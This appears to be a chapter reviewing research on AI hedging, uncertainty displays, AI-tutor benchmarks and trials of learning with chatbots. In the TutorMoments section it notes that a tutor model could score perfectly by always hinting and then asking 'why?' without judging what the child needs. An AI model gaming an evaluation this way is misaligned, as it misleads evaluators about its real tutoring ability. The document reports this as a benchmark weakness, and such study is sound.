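Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, followed hedges all the way to a final answer. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and everyone could use the web. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of the groups, half of the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The results, in percent, were:

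| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6 | 67.9 | 88.7 | 40.1 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8 | 72.8 | 90.2 | 47.8 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 64.7 |

First-person hedges significantly raised people's accuracy. People caught more of the AI's wrong answers and were no less accurate when it was right (last two columns). General hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. When a reply had a first-person hedge, people were less likely to say they had based their answer on the AI (57% against 73%) and more likely to say they had searched the web (34% against 23%).

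Still, people with no AI did at least as well as any other group. Nearly all of them (93%) searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI without hedges. The AI was a poor advisor because it was wrong half the time, and the hedges mostly undid the harm it caused.

That error rate also affects whether the hedges would help elsewhere. Kim and colleagues placed them at random, so hedged replies were no more likely to be wrong than others. Within the group that saw general hedges, a hedge made people 15 percentage points more likely to be correct when the AI was wrong, but 12 points less likely when it was right. With equal numbers of right and wrong replies, that is a small net gain. If the effects stayed the same, hedges would lower readers' overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, and would lower it by about 9 points if the AI was right 90% of the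 time. For first-person hedges, the break-even point is about 70%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but a good modern model should be well past both thresholds on many questions. On those questions, hedges help only if they appear mainly in wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues also looked at what happens when hedges match the model's confidence. From their existing data, they kept only the responses where the wording a person saw happened to match how sure the model was. In this subset, people's confidence came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, those answers were no more accurate. People went along with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been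 right on 39% of those questions.

The people in Kim and colleagues' study could search, which probably explains much of the difference. The trainee is in a better position than either group, because she can answer the question in seconds by checking the bottle.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more precise marking helps. They gave 192 people, 48 in each group, eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw a single bar with the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each argument for or against the main claim. A third saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of the word. The text of the answer was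 the same for everyone. In percent:

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 65.7 | 82.7 | 48.3 |
| Whole answer | 65.7 | 61.7 | 76.6 | 44.9 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9 | 64.6 | 82.0 | 48.1 |
| Words | 73.0 | 64.8 | 88.6 | 42.7 |

Red shading on the words the model was unsure of made people agree with the AI more, the reverse of what a warning should do. Acceptance of both right and wrong answers rose by about 6 points, so the two effects cancelled out. Perhaps a few red words made the unshaded ones look safe. A model can also be unsure of a word only because several synonyms would fit, in which case the shading doesn't reflect doubt about the facts. Some participants called the shading "visual noise", while others found it useful for deciding what to check.

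The reasoning diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. The chance that someone clicked a link in the answer fell from 56% to 32%, and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. Participants who saw the diagram were also less confident in their own answers than those who saw no uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. This is worrying because the model had produced both the arguments and their scores.

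None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The study can't show that precision alone caused the other differences, because each display also used its own graphics and its own way of estimating doubt, and the diagram gave people extra arguments to read. The researchers chose this to reflect how such displays work in practice. They also left the estimates uncorrected, so some wrong answers came with little sign of doubt, and better estimates might have helped more.

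Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, start from the idea that "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it". Their interface picks out and ranks the doubtful claims in a long answer, explains what might be wrong with each (for example, a location might be confused with another) and suggests how to check it. Eighteen regular users of language models tried it on answers of the kind a student might use as background for a group assignment. For comparison, they tried a simpler version that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Each time, they could make only five checks before passing the text to a teammate.

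With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes on average, compared with 29, and reported less mental effort. They wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims that turned out to be fine, compared with 1.75. Their verdicts on the claims they checked were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5%, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

A drawback of the ranking is that people stopped checking unmarked sentences. If one of those contained an error, one participant said, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 participants raised concerns about reading only the marked parts or losing the sense of the whole. A tool like this needs to catch most errors, because its users may be less likely to find the rest than if they had read the answer without it.

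### Do readers ignore constant hedging?

Many people suspect that users will soon learn to skip a model's hedges if it hedges all the time. The evidence is thin and mixed.

The Japanese results offer some support. Hedges are more common in Japanese than in English, and the same bilingual people gave them less weight in Japanese. But the two languages have different conventions, and a Japanese hedge used partly out of politeness may never have signalled much doubt. The results therefore don't show that English speakers would stop noticing "probably" after a month of using a cautious chatbot.

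In contrast, people in Kim and colleagues' study still treated hedged replies differently even though half of the replies were hedged. But the study covered only eight questions in about 20 minutes, which is hardly long enough for people to tire of hedging. Even in that time, first-person hedges lowered participants' wish to use the system again from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". General hedges had no such effect. A developer who watches satisfaction scores might be tempted to remove first-person hedges, even though they helped people most.

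Readers may also learn to ignore hedges, even when a model uses them as well as it can. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model whose confidence is well calibrated but only moderately good at picking out its own errors. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to discard more than half of its right ones. If it marked those answers as doubtful instead, then out of 100 answers it would mark about 23 of the 25 wrong ones, but also at least 37 right ones. Anyone who checked would find that more than 60% of the warnings were false alarms, and could reasonably start to skip them. Marking fewer answers would make each warning more believable but leave more errors unmarked.

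To settle the question, researchers would need to follow people for weeks, showing some a hedge on one answer in ten and others a hedge on nearly every answer. None of the experiments above lasted more than two sittings.

### Does the signal change anything?

The word shading and the reasoning diagram pass Bao's test because they changed what people did. One raised agreement and the other reduced checking, but neither helped people reach more correct answers. A better test is whether a signal leads readers to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Of the signals here, "I'm not sure, but..." comes closest to passing, but people who saw it were still wrong on about half of the questions that the AI got wrong.

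"Check the label" goes further than any of those hedges because it gives the trainee something to do. U-Lens made similar suggestions, and its users followed the main one in 43 of 90 checks. But the study required each user to make five checks before finishing, while the trainee doesn't have to check the label at all.

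## Teaching value: what a response does to help someone learn

A reminder to check the label may protect today's patient, but it doesn't teach the trainee to do the sum. Say they try it themselves and send the chatbot their working: "100 mg in 5 mL is 20 mg per mL, and 250 × 20 = 5,000, so 5,000 mL?" They have multiplied where they needed to divide. A tutor who reads this has five things to do:

1. Diagnose the mistake. The trainee may have misremembered the method, or may not understand what "20 mg per mL" means. These need different help, and the message doesn't settle which it is.
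2. Locate it. The first step is right and the second is wrong.
3. Decide how much help to give.
4. Give it in a form the trainee can act on. "Have another think" leaves them where they were, while "how much medicine is in 10 mL?" is a sum they can do.
5. Check that they have understood. "Got it, thanks" proves little. If they can get 7.5 mL for the next patient (180 mg, at 120 mg per 5 mL), that proves more.

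The third step is the hardest to judge. Here are four possible replies, from most help to least:

| Reply | Wording | Left for the trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "It's 12.5 mL." | Nothing |
| Explanation | "The second step should be a division. Each mL contains 20 mg, so you need to know how many 20s there are in 250. That's 12.5 mL." | Following the reasoning |
| Hint | "20 mg per mL is right, but the next step isn't. 10 mL would give 200 mg, so you need a bit more than that." | Fixing the mistake |
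| Question | "5,000 mL is five litres. What does the 20 tell you?" | Finding the mistake and fixing it |

The hint and the question are scaffolding, partial help that leaves the learner to do the step that matters. But someone who doesn't know what "per" means needs the explanation first, and the question may only frustrate them. In 2007, the education researchers Koedinger and Aleven called this tension the assistance dilemma, because withholding help can frustrate a student while giving it freely can lead to shallow learning.

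### Scoring a single reply

Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, turned most of these steps into a scoring scheme. Their benchmark, MRBench, has 192 maths conversations that stop just after the student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Human tutors and seven language models each supplied the next reply, and raters judged it on eight dimensions. The table shows the percentage of replies that got the desired label:

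| Dimension | Desired label | Expert tutors | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Recognises the mistake | 76 | 94 | 94 |
| Mistake location | Points to where it is | 63 | 84 | 84 |
| Revealing of the answer | Doesn't reveal it | 91 | 53 | 81 |
| Providing guidance | Gives correct, relevant help | 67 | 76 | 77 |
| Actionability | Makes the next step clear | 76 | 46 | 74 |
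| Coherence | Fits what the student said | 79 | 90 | 92 |
| Tutor tone | Encouraging | 92 | 38 | 16 |
| Human-likeness | Sounds natural | 88 | 90 | 91 |

GPT-4 recognised mistakes more often than the experts did, but it gave away the answer 47% of the time, which left the student with no next step to take. Maurya and colleagues concluded that it was good at answering questions but relatively poor at tutoring. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

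The scheme is still in use, and its main weakness is that the desired labels are the same in every conversation. Revealing the answer always counts as a fault, even after the student has tried six times. The question about the 20 would lose marks for not locating the mistake, although a tutor might deliberately leave that to the student. Such choices may partly explain the experts' low score on locating mistakes. The raters had postgraduate degrees in computer science but weren't required to have teaching experience, so they may not have recognised these choices as deliberate.

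Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, in *TUTORBENCH*, avoided a single scheme by having subject experts write a separate rubric for each of 1,490 examples. The examples come from high-school science, maths and computing. Each asks the model to clear up a student's confusion, give feedback on a wrong solution, or offer a hint to someone who is stuck. A critical criterion has a weight of 5 and a minor one a weight of 1. Something the reply mustn't do, such as giving the final answer when the task was to offer a hint, can have a weight of −5. An LLM judge decides which criteria apply to the reply, and then

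score = total weight of the criteria that apply / total of the positive weights

A rubric on this pattern for a hint about the syrup might be:

- 5 points for saying that the second step is wrong
- 5 points for helping the trainee see what "20 mg per mL" means
- 1 point for being brief
- −5 points for giving the final answer

The positive weights add up to 11. The hint in the earlier table earns all of them and scores 11/11, or 100%. The explanation earns the same 11 points but loses 5 for giving the answer, so it scores 6/11, or 55%. The question doesn't identify the wrong step, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6 points and also scores 55%. The bare answer earns 1 point for brevity and loses 5 for giving the answer, so it scores (1 − 5)/11, or −36%. The formula can produce negative scores, although Srinivasa and colleagues describe the range as 0 to 1. The explanation and the question tie, even though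 the explanation leaves the trainee almost nothing to work out and the question leaves nearly everything.

The rubrics can also reward saying too much at once. In an example from Srinivasa and colleagues, the model has to give a hint to a student who is stuck on a standard deviation. One criterion, worth 5 points, requires the reply to explain that the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A tutor who saved that explanation for the next turn would lose those points.

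This probably hurt ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers to guide students through problems. It scored 47%, compared with 55% for ordinary GPT-5. Srinivasa and colleagues explain that study mode often gave part of the help and ended with a question, which a test of single replies can't credit. But even its complete replies were shorter and met fewer of the criteria. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 56%. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only examples on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%.

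### How models compare with human tutors

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compares 2,444 replies from expert tutors, novice tutors and the seven MRBench models. Each reply gets a score from 0 to 8, the sum of its ratings on four of the dimensions (identification, location, guidance and actionability). On average, the larger models scored close to the experts, and the novices scored far lower. The score leaves out whether a reply reveals the answer, so models lost no points directly for solving the problem for the student, and the finding is narrower than the title suggests.

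The models also wrote longer and more polite replies than the experts and pressed students less to correct or explain their own work. Among replies to the same mistake, an increase of one standard deviation in pressing for accuracy went with a score 0.59 points higher, while the same increase in politeness went with a score 0.16 points lower. A reply such as "That is a good try" is kind but gives the student no information about the mistake. The figure for accuracy is less reliable than it looks, however, because a classifier measured how hard each reply pressed. In a check against human labels, the classifier ranked a reply that pressed for accuracy above one that didn't only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

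People with teaching experience slightly preferred an AI tutor to human tutors in a blind test. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 35 of them the first five turns of 210 pairs of maths conversations. One tutor in each pair was a person and the other was MWPTutor, a system that adds rules to GPT-4 to stop it from giving wrong feedback. Nobody told the raters that AI was involved. Five people judged each pair, and the score was the number of votes for the AI minus the number for the person. On average, the AI led by 0.65 votes on empathy and by 0.55 on both scaffolding and conciseness. Its lead of 0.25 on engagement could be due to chance.

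Several things make this lead hard to interpret. The raters often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.11 to 0.25. Each rater's scores for different qualities matched more closely than different raters' scores for the same quality, which suggests a halo effect. An AI played the student in every conversation, and the human tutors knew it, so they may not have tried as hard as they would with a child.

Engagement ratings averaged +1.42 in MWPTutor's favour when it picked up from the last correct step in the student's work, but −0.84 when it ignored that work and started again. Raters evidently value a tutor who builds on what the student has done, though they couldn't see the student's original solution and so couldn't tell when starting again was justified.

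Correct advice doesn't help a student much if it addresses the wrong mistake. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues studied 249 exchanges from a 2024 C++ course between students and CodeHelp, an AI tutor that helps with debugging but tries not to give solutions. Two experts judged every reply. On average, they found the guidance accurate in 89% of replies and the next steps correct in 85%. But they found that CodeHelp had fully identified the student's mistake in only 52%, located it in 51% and given relevant guidance in 40%.

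Shin and colleagues then used a Rasch model to adjust for the experts' strictness. Identifying and locating the mistake were the hardest criteria in this model, with an average reply having an 18% to 19% chance of meeting each one. Providing guidance was easier, at 50%, although it ranked last in the raw percentages. It isn't clear why the order changed, because a Rasch model normally keeps the raw order when, as here, both experts score everything and are about equally strict. In both analyses, CodeHelp was much better at giving correct information than at working out what had gone wrong.

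### Knowing when to hold back

Whether a hint is the right move depends on the student, so a fixed list of good behaviours can only go so far. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced a test in which the right move changes from moment to moment. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, describe how it works:

1. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real one-to-one sessions with American children, mostly of primary-school age. They marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making the task easier and asking the child to think harder.
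2. Several teachers said what each moment called for, and the majority view became the standard.
3. A language model reads the transcript up to that moment and takes over as tutor for three turns. Another model plays the child.
4. An LLM judge decides whether the tutor made the task easier, asked for harder thinking, or helped too much.

Zhang and colleagues call the first move scaffolding, meaning anything that makes the task easier, and the second "pushing for rigor". A tutor can push by asking why an answer is right, setting a harder problem or letting the child work alone. The trainee needs support after answering 5,000 mL. Once they have worked out 12.5 mL and then 7.5 mL unaided, asking "why do you divide?" is better than explaining again, which would be too much help.

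The test has 260 moments of each kind and gives three scores. The first is the share of moments calling for support in which the tutor gave it without helping too much. The second is the share of moments calling for a push in which the tutor pushed without helping too much. The third is the share of all 520 moments in which the tutor didn't help too much. Helping too little lowers the first score, and helping too much lowers all three.

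Each model worked under two prompts. The plain one told it only to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The other explained when to support, when to push and what too much help means. The table shows the percentages for each, with the plain prompt first:

| Tutor | Support when needed | Push when ready | Not too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 / 86 | 21 / 83 | 46 / 90 |
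| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 / 90 | 22 / 71 | 55 / 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 / 77 | 5 / 53 | 17 / 67 |
| Human tutors | 46 | 18 | 50 |

With the plain prompt, the seven models in the study helped too much in 40% to 83% of the moments and rarely pushed. Ai2 warns against concluding that models tutor better than people, because the teachers looked for moments where the human tutors could have done better.

The detailed prompt made a large difference, but it also showed the models what the judge would look for. A model can score well without judging whether the student needs support or a push, because the first two scores allow a tutor to do both in the same replay. A tutor that gave a small hint and then asked "why?" every time could get 100% on every score.

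To detect this, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each tutor's mix of moves changed between the two kinds of moment, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all moves of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is a move's share of the tutor's actions when a push is right, and q is its share when support is right. If the tutor uses the same mix of moves in both cases, D is zero. If the tutor asks for reasons in 30% of actions when a push is right and 10% when support is right, and all other actions count as a single move, D is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.15.

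The human tutors scored 0.18. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.05 with the plain prompt, so it did much the same thing whatever the child needed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.18 with both prompts, even though its score for pushing rose from 21% to 83%. It seems to have started pushing more often overall without getting better at choosing when to push. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.13 to 0.35. With the detailed prompt, most models pushed mainly by asking for explanations. The human tutors were much more likely than the models to step back and let the child work.

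The exact percentages depend on the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which made mistakes. It agreed closely with teachers about support but missed 45% of the pushes they had noted. Of the cases it flagged for too much help, 72% had drawn the same complaint from at least one teacher, but only 36% from two or more. Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the tutors, so its high scores deserve some caution. These limitations don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between the two prompts.

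Developers can also train a model to tutor this way. In *CONVOLEARN*, Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on conversations in which certified teachers drew out a simulated student's ideas about earth science. Other teachers rated the fine-tuned model as competitive with a strong commercial model.

### Do students take the help?

Even a well-judged hint is useless if the student ignores it. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, looked at both sides of 9,490 chats, about 2,800 of them between real students and chatbots. An LLM judge scored how much scaffolding each tutor turn offered, from 1 to 5. It also scored the student's uptake, from +1 for answering the tutor's question or trying the suggested step to −1 for setting a different direction. Two people who reviewed 282 chats agreed with 79% of the uptake scores.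 Here are the averages for five of the nine collections:

| Collection | Tutor | Student | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Person | Simulated | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| QATD2k | Person | Real, school | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| RECIPE4U | AI told to scaffold | Real, university | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | AI told to scaffold | Real, university | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat | AI with no such instructions | Real, university | 1.67 | −0.02 |

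Researchers use collections like the first two to build and test AI tutors, so they work mostly with students who cooperate. The university students using real chatbots cooperated much less. In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot kept offering hints until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

Simulated students can't be the whole explanation, because the real children in QATD2k followed their human tutors just as readily. Neagu and colleagues point out that ignoring a chatbot has no social consequences, since students can't seem rude or incapable to anyone. This explanation is plausible, but the collections also differ in the students' ages, the subjects and who starts the conversation. Real students using Khan Academy's AI tutor had an uptake of 0.68, though those chats were selected as good examples.

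In the real chats, the correlation between scaffolding and uptake was only about 0.3. Neagu and colleagues think the student's situation matters more, including how long they have been stuck, what is at stake and whether they want to learn the material or just finish. They also argue that students who bypass a tutor's hints aren't necessarily harming their learning. Two of their examples support this. A Khan Academy student whose tutor asked for the quadratic formula wanted to know if another method would work, and scored −0.5. A university student who had received a full solution replied with their own working, perhaps to check it, and scored −1. The trainee would also get a low score for answering "What does the 20 tell you?" with "Can I do what you want over what you've got, times the volume?", even though that method gives the right answer (250/100 × 5 = 12.5) and a sensible tutor would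 say yes.

Education researchers distinguish instrumental help-seeking, in which students ask for just enough help to stay in control of the task, from executive help-seeking, in which they hand the task over. "Just tell me" sounds like executive help-seeking, but it may still be reasonable from someone who has struggled for two hours or has a patient waiting. The chat alone often doesn't show whether the person is in such a situation.

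The examples prove that some bypassing is harmless, but not how much. Neagu and colleagues didn't ask the students what they wanted or test what they had learned. Another reason for caution dates from 2004, when Baker and colleagues described students who "gamed" tutoring software by clicking through its hints and guessing systematically until it gave them the answer.

Neagu and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot should give in or steer students back when they ignore its hints. It can sometimes do a little of both. If the trainee says "just tell me", the model could reply: "12.5 mL. You multiplied by 20 where you needed to divide. Do you want to try the next one yourself?" MRBench's raters would mark this down for revealing the answer, but it gives the trainee what they asked for, points out the mistake and offers a way to check that they have understood it.

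## Teaching value: what learners can do afterwards

Suppose the trainee does ten dose calculations with the chatbot open and gets all ten right. The score would be the same whether they had copied every answer or only used the chatbot to check their own working. To find out what the trainee learned, someone has to take the chatbot away and set another problem. Researchers do this in four main ways:

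- An immediate unaided test comes straight after practice and sets similar problems, such as 180 mg from a syrup of 120 mg per 5 mL.
- A retention test sets similar problems days or weeks later.
- A transfer test sets a new kind of problem that depends on the same idea. If a patient needs 1,000 mL of fluid over eight hours, the trainee has to see that this is also a rate, and that the drip should run at 125 mL an hour.
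- Teach-back asks learners to explain the material in their own words, for example by telling another student why they divided by 20.

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others. The trainee might remember the steps for a few hours but forget them by the following week, or get every syrup right without being able to explain why the method works.

### Better practice, worse exams

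*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) found that students can do much better during practice and still learn less. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Each session had a lesson, a practice period, and then an exam on the same ideas without laptops, books or notes. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot. The rest used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers.

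Compared with the textbook group, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. These are relative differences, so if the textbook group had averaged 30 marks out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam.

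Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, and the chatbot's answers were right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor gave hints, but it also differed in accuracy because its instructions included the correct solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of hints and accuracy. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so any harm that came from copying wrong answers has probably shrunk.

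University courses have produced similar gaps between practice and exams. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a trial of GPTutor, which combines a chatbot with a tool that reviews students' proofs, in a discrete mathematics course. Among the 148 students, those who got access earlier did better on homework but no better in exams. Students who used the chatbot more tended to score lower in exams, but there was no such link for the proof reviewer. Students with less confidence in their ability used both tools more, so the chatbot may have attracted people who were already struggling.

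In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of a statistics course, the group that scored highest on the practice task did not score highest on the exam. Students who used a chatbot without restraint averaged 66% on the last practice task and 56% on the final exam, which everyone took without help. Students who used it in a guided way averaged 52% and 70%. The researchers grouped students by how they actually behaved, and the groups were small enough that chance could explain the gap in exam scores.

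*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a smaller difference with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help in the middle phase of the experiment later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with, so the raw gap doesn't show that the help slowed them down. But their scores during the middle phase overstated what they could do alone afterwards.

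### Programmers with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software engineers, most of them junior. The engineers used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

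The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. That gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic, which ran the study, describes it as "17% lower". The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain faults in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The assistant could supply correct code, so bad answers probably don't explain the AI group's lower score.

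The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI find and fix the bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Got the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
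| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, much the same as the people who had no AI. People chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have scored higher because they were better programmers, rather than because asking questions protects learning. The groups are also tiny.

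### Trials in which learners gained

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a custom-built AI tutor at Harvard with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of mostly listening. Over two weeks, 194 physics undergraduates each took one lesson with the tutor and one in class, on surface tension and fluid flow. They learned more than twice as much from the AI tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. Miller told the university's newspaper that the course was already "very, very well taught", so this was a demanding comparison. The researchers suggest using such tutors to introduce new material before class, which would free class time for harder problems and group work (Harvard Gazette, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course*, 2024). The study measured gains from before to after a single lesson, so it is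 not known how much of the advantage lasted until the end of term.

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a maths platform, ran a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the researchers explain that a pupil who got a question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The platform chose at random whether each chat came from a human tutor or from LearnLM, with a human tutor approving or rewriting every message. The table shows the percentage of pupils who succeeded at each stage:

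| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| Got the first question of the next topic right | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

Human tutoring beat the hint by about 26 points when learners retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. A trial that stopped after the retry would have greatly overstated the value of tutoring.

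LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is not conclusive. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, and the researchers put the chance that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Human tutors also edited or rewrote about a quarter of its messages, so the trial is weak evidence of how LearnLM would perform alone. Nearly half of those edits changed the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described a child asking "Can I go now?" while the model tried to explore a correct answer further.

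*StudentBench* (2026) measured gains on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for US graduate schools. One AI tutor produced gains statistically equivalent to an expert human tutor's (p = .044). Unlike in most tests, a low p-value in an equivalence test is evidence that two results are close. The AI tutor cost about 1/918 as much per percentage point gained, or about five cents for every $50 the human tutor would cost.

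In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested ordinary chatbots with 211 undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it. Half the computer labs allowed any generative AI, and the others allowed only traditional sources. All students took the tests without AI. Straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the other group, which then averaged 50.0%.

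In standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing trials, the lead shrank only from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores on the later test were less spread out. An effect of 0.21 would put the average student in the AI group above about 58% of the comparison group. Essays that students wrote without AI a week later were also 0.24 standard deviations better.

Contractor and Reyes read the AI users' chat logs and classed 61% as working with the AI and 9% as having it do the work. The second group submitted higher-rated essays in the first session but had no advantage a week later. That fits the study of programmers, although the second group had only about seven people.

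### Explaining a topic to a friend

Melumad and Yun used a form of teach-back in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In the basic version, people learned about a topic such as planting a vegetable garden, either from a chatbot or through a Google search, and then wrote advice to a friend. The chatbot users spent less time learning, put less thought into the advice and wrote shorter, more generic texts. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) reports that another 1,501 people, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and informative and were less willing to follow it.

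To check whether the chatbot had just given people less information, Melumad and Yun ran a version with 1,979 people in which everyone saw the same facts, either as a set of linked web pages or as a chatbot's summary (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). The summary still led to weaker advice. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad reports that adding live web links to a chatbot's answers didn't help either, because people who had read the summary had little motivation to open them.

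The experiments can't settle whether the chatbot users knew less or just tried less. Participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so someone who learned plenty about tomatoes may still have written short, dull advice. The difference matters for the trainee, who might try harder when a patient depends on the answer but would still have any gap in knowledge. Giving participants a factual test as well as the advice task would help to separate the two explanations.

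### Why the results differ

For a nursing trainee, the closest summary of the evidence is *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*. It combines 12 trials, with 955 students, of language models as personal learning aids. The models raised scores on theory tests by 0.53 standard deviations on average, but a new trial's true effect would probably fall anywhere from −0.81 (serious harm) to +1.88 (a very large benefit). The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Because the effects vary so much, the average is little use for deciding whether a particular chatbot will help a particular trainee.

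Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reached a "conditional yes" after reviewing 88 studies of AI tutoring. They concluded that learning depends on how the help is structured, how far learners engage, what the AI is compared with and when the test takes place. The main trials differ on all four:

| Trial | Help from the AI | Compared with | Unaided test | Effect of AI |
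|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Answers on request | Textbook and notes | Same session | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints | Textbook and notes | Same session | No clear difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code on request | Coding by hand | Straight afterwards | 17 points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Anything | Reading and web search | A week later | 3.9 points higher |
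| LearnLM and Eedi | Questions that withhold the answer | Human tutor | Next topic | 5.5 points higher, uncertain |

Contractor and Reyes let students ask for anything, including a finished essay, and still found a gain, so withholding answers can't be the whole explanation. It seems to matter more whether learners keep doing the kind of work the test will demand. Their students asked the chatbot to explain concepts more often than to do anything else, and the test was about concepts. In the Turkish school, the exam required students to solve problems, and most of the GPT Base group had left the solving to the chatbot. An AI tutor that refuses to give answers forces students to do that work themselves, but motivated students may do it anyway.

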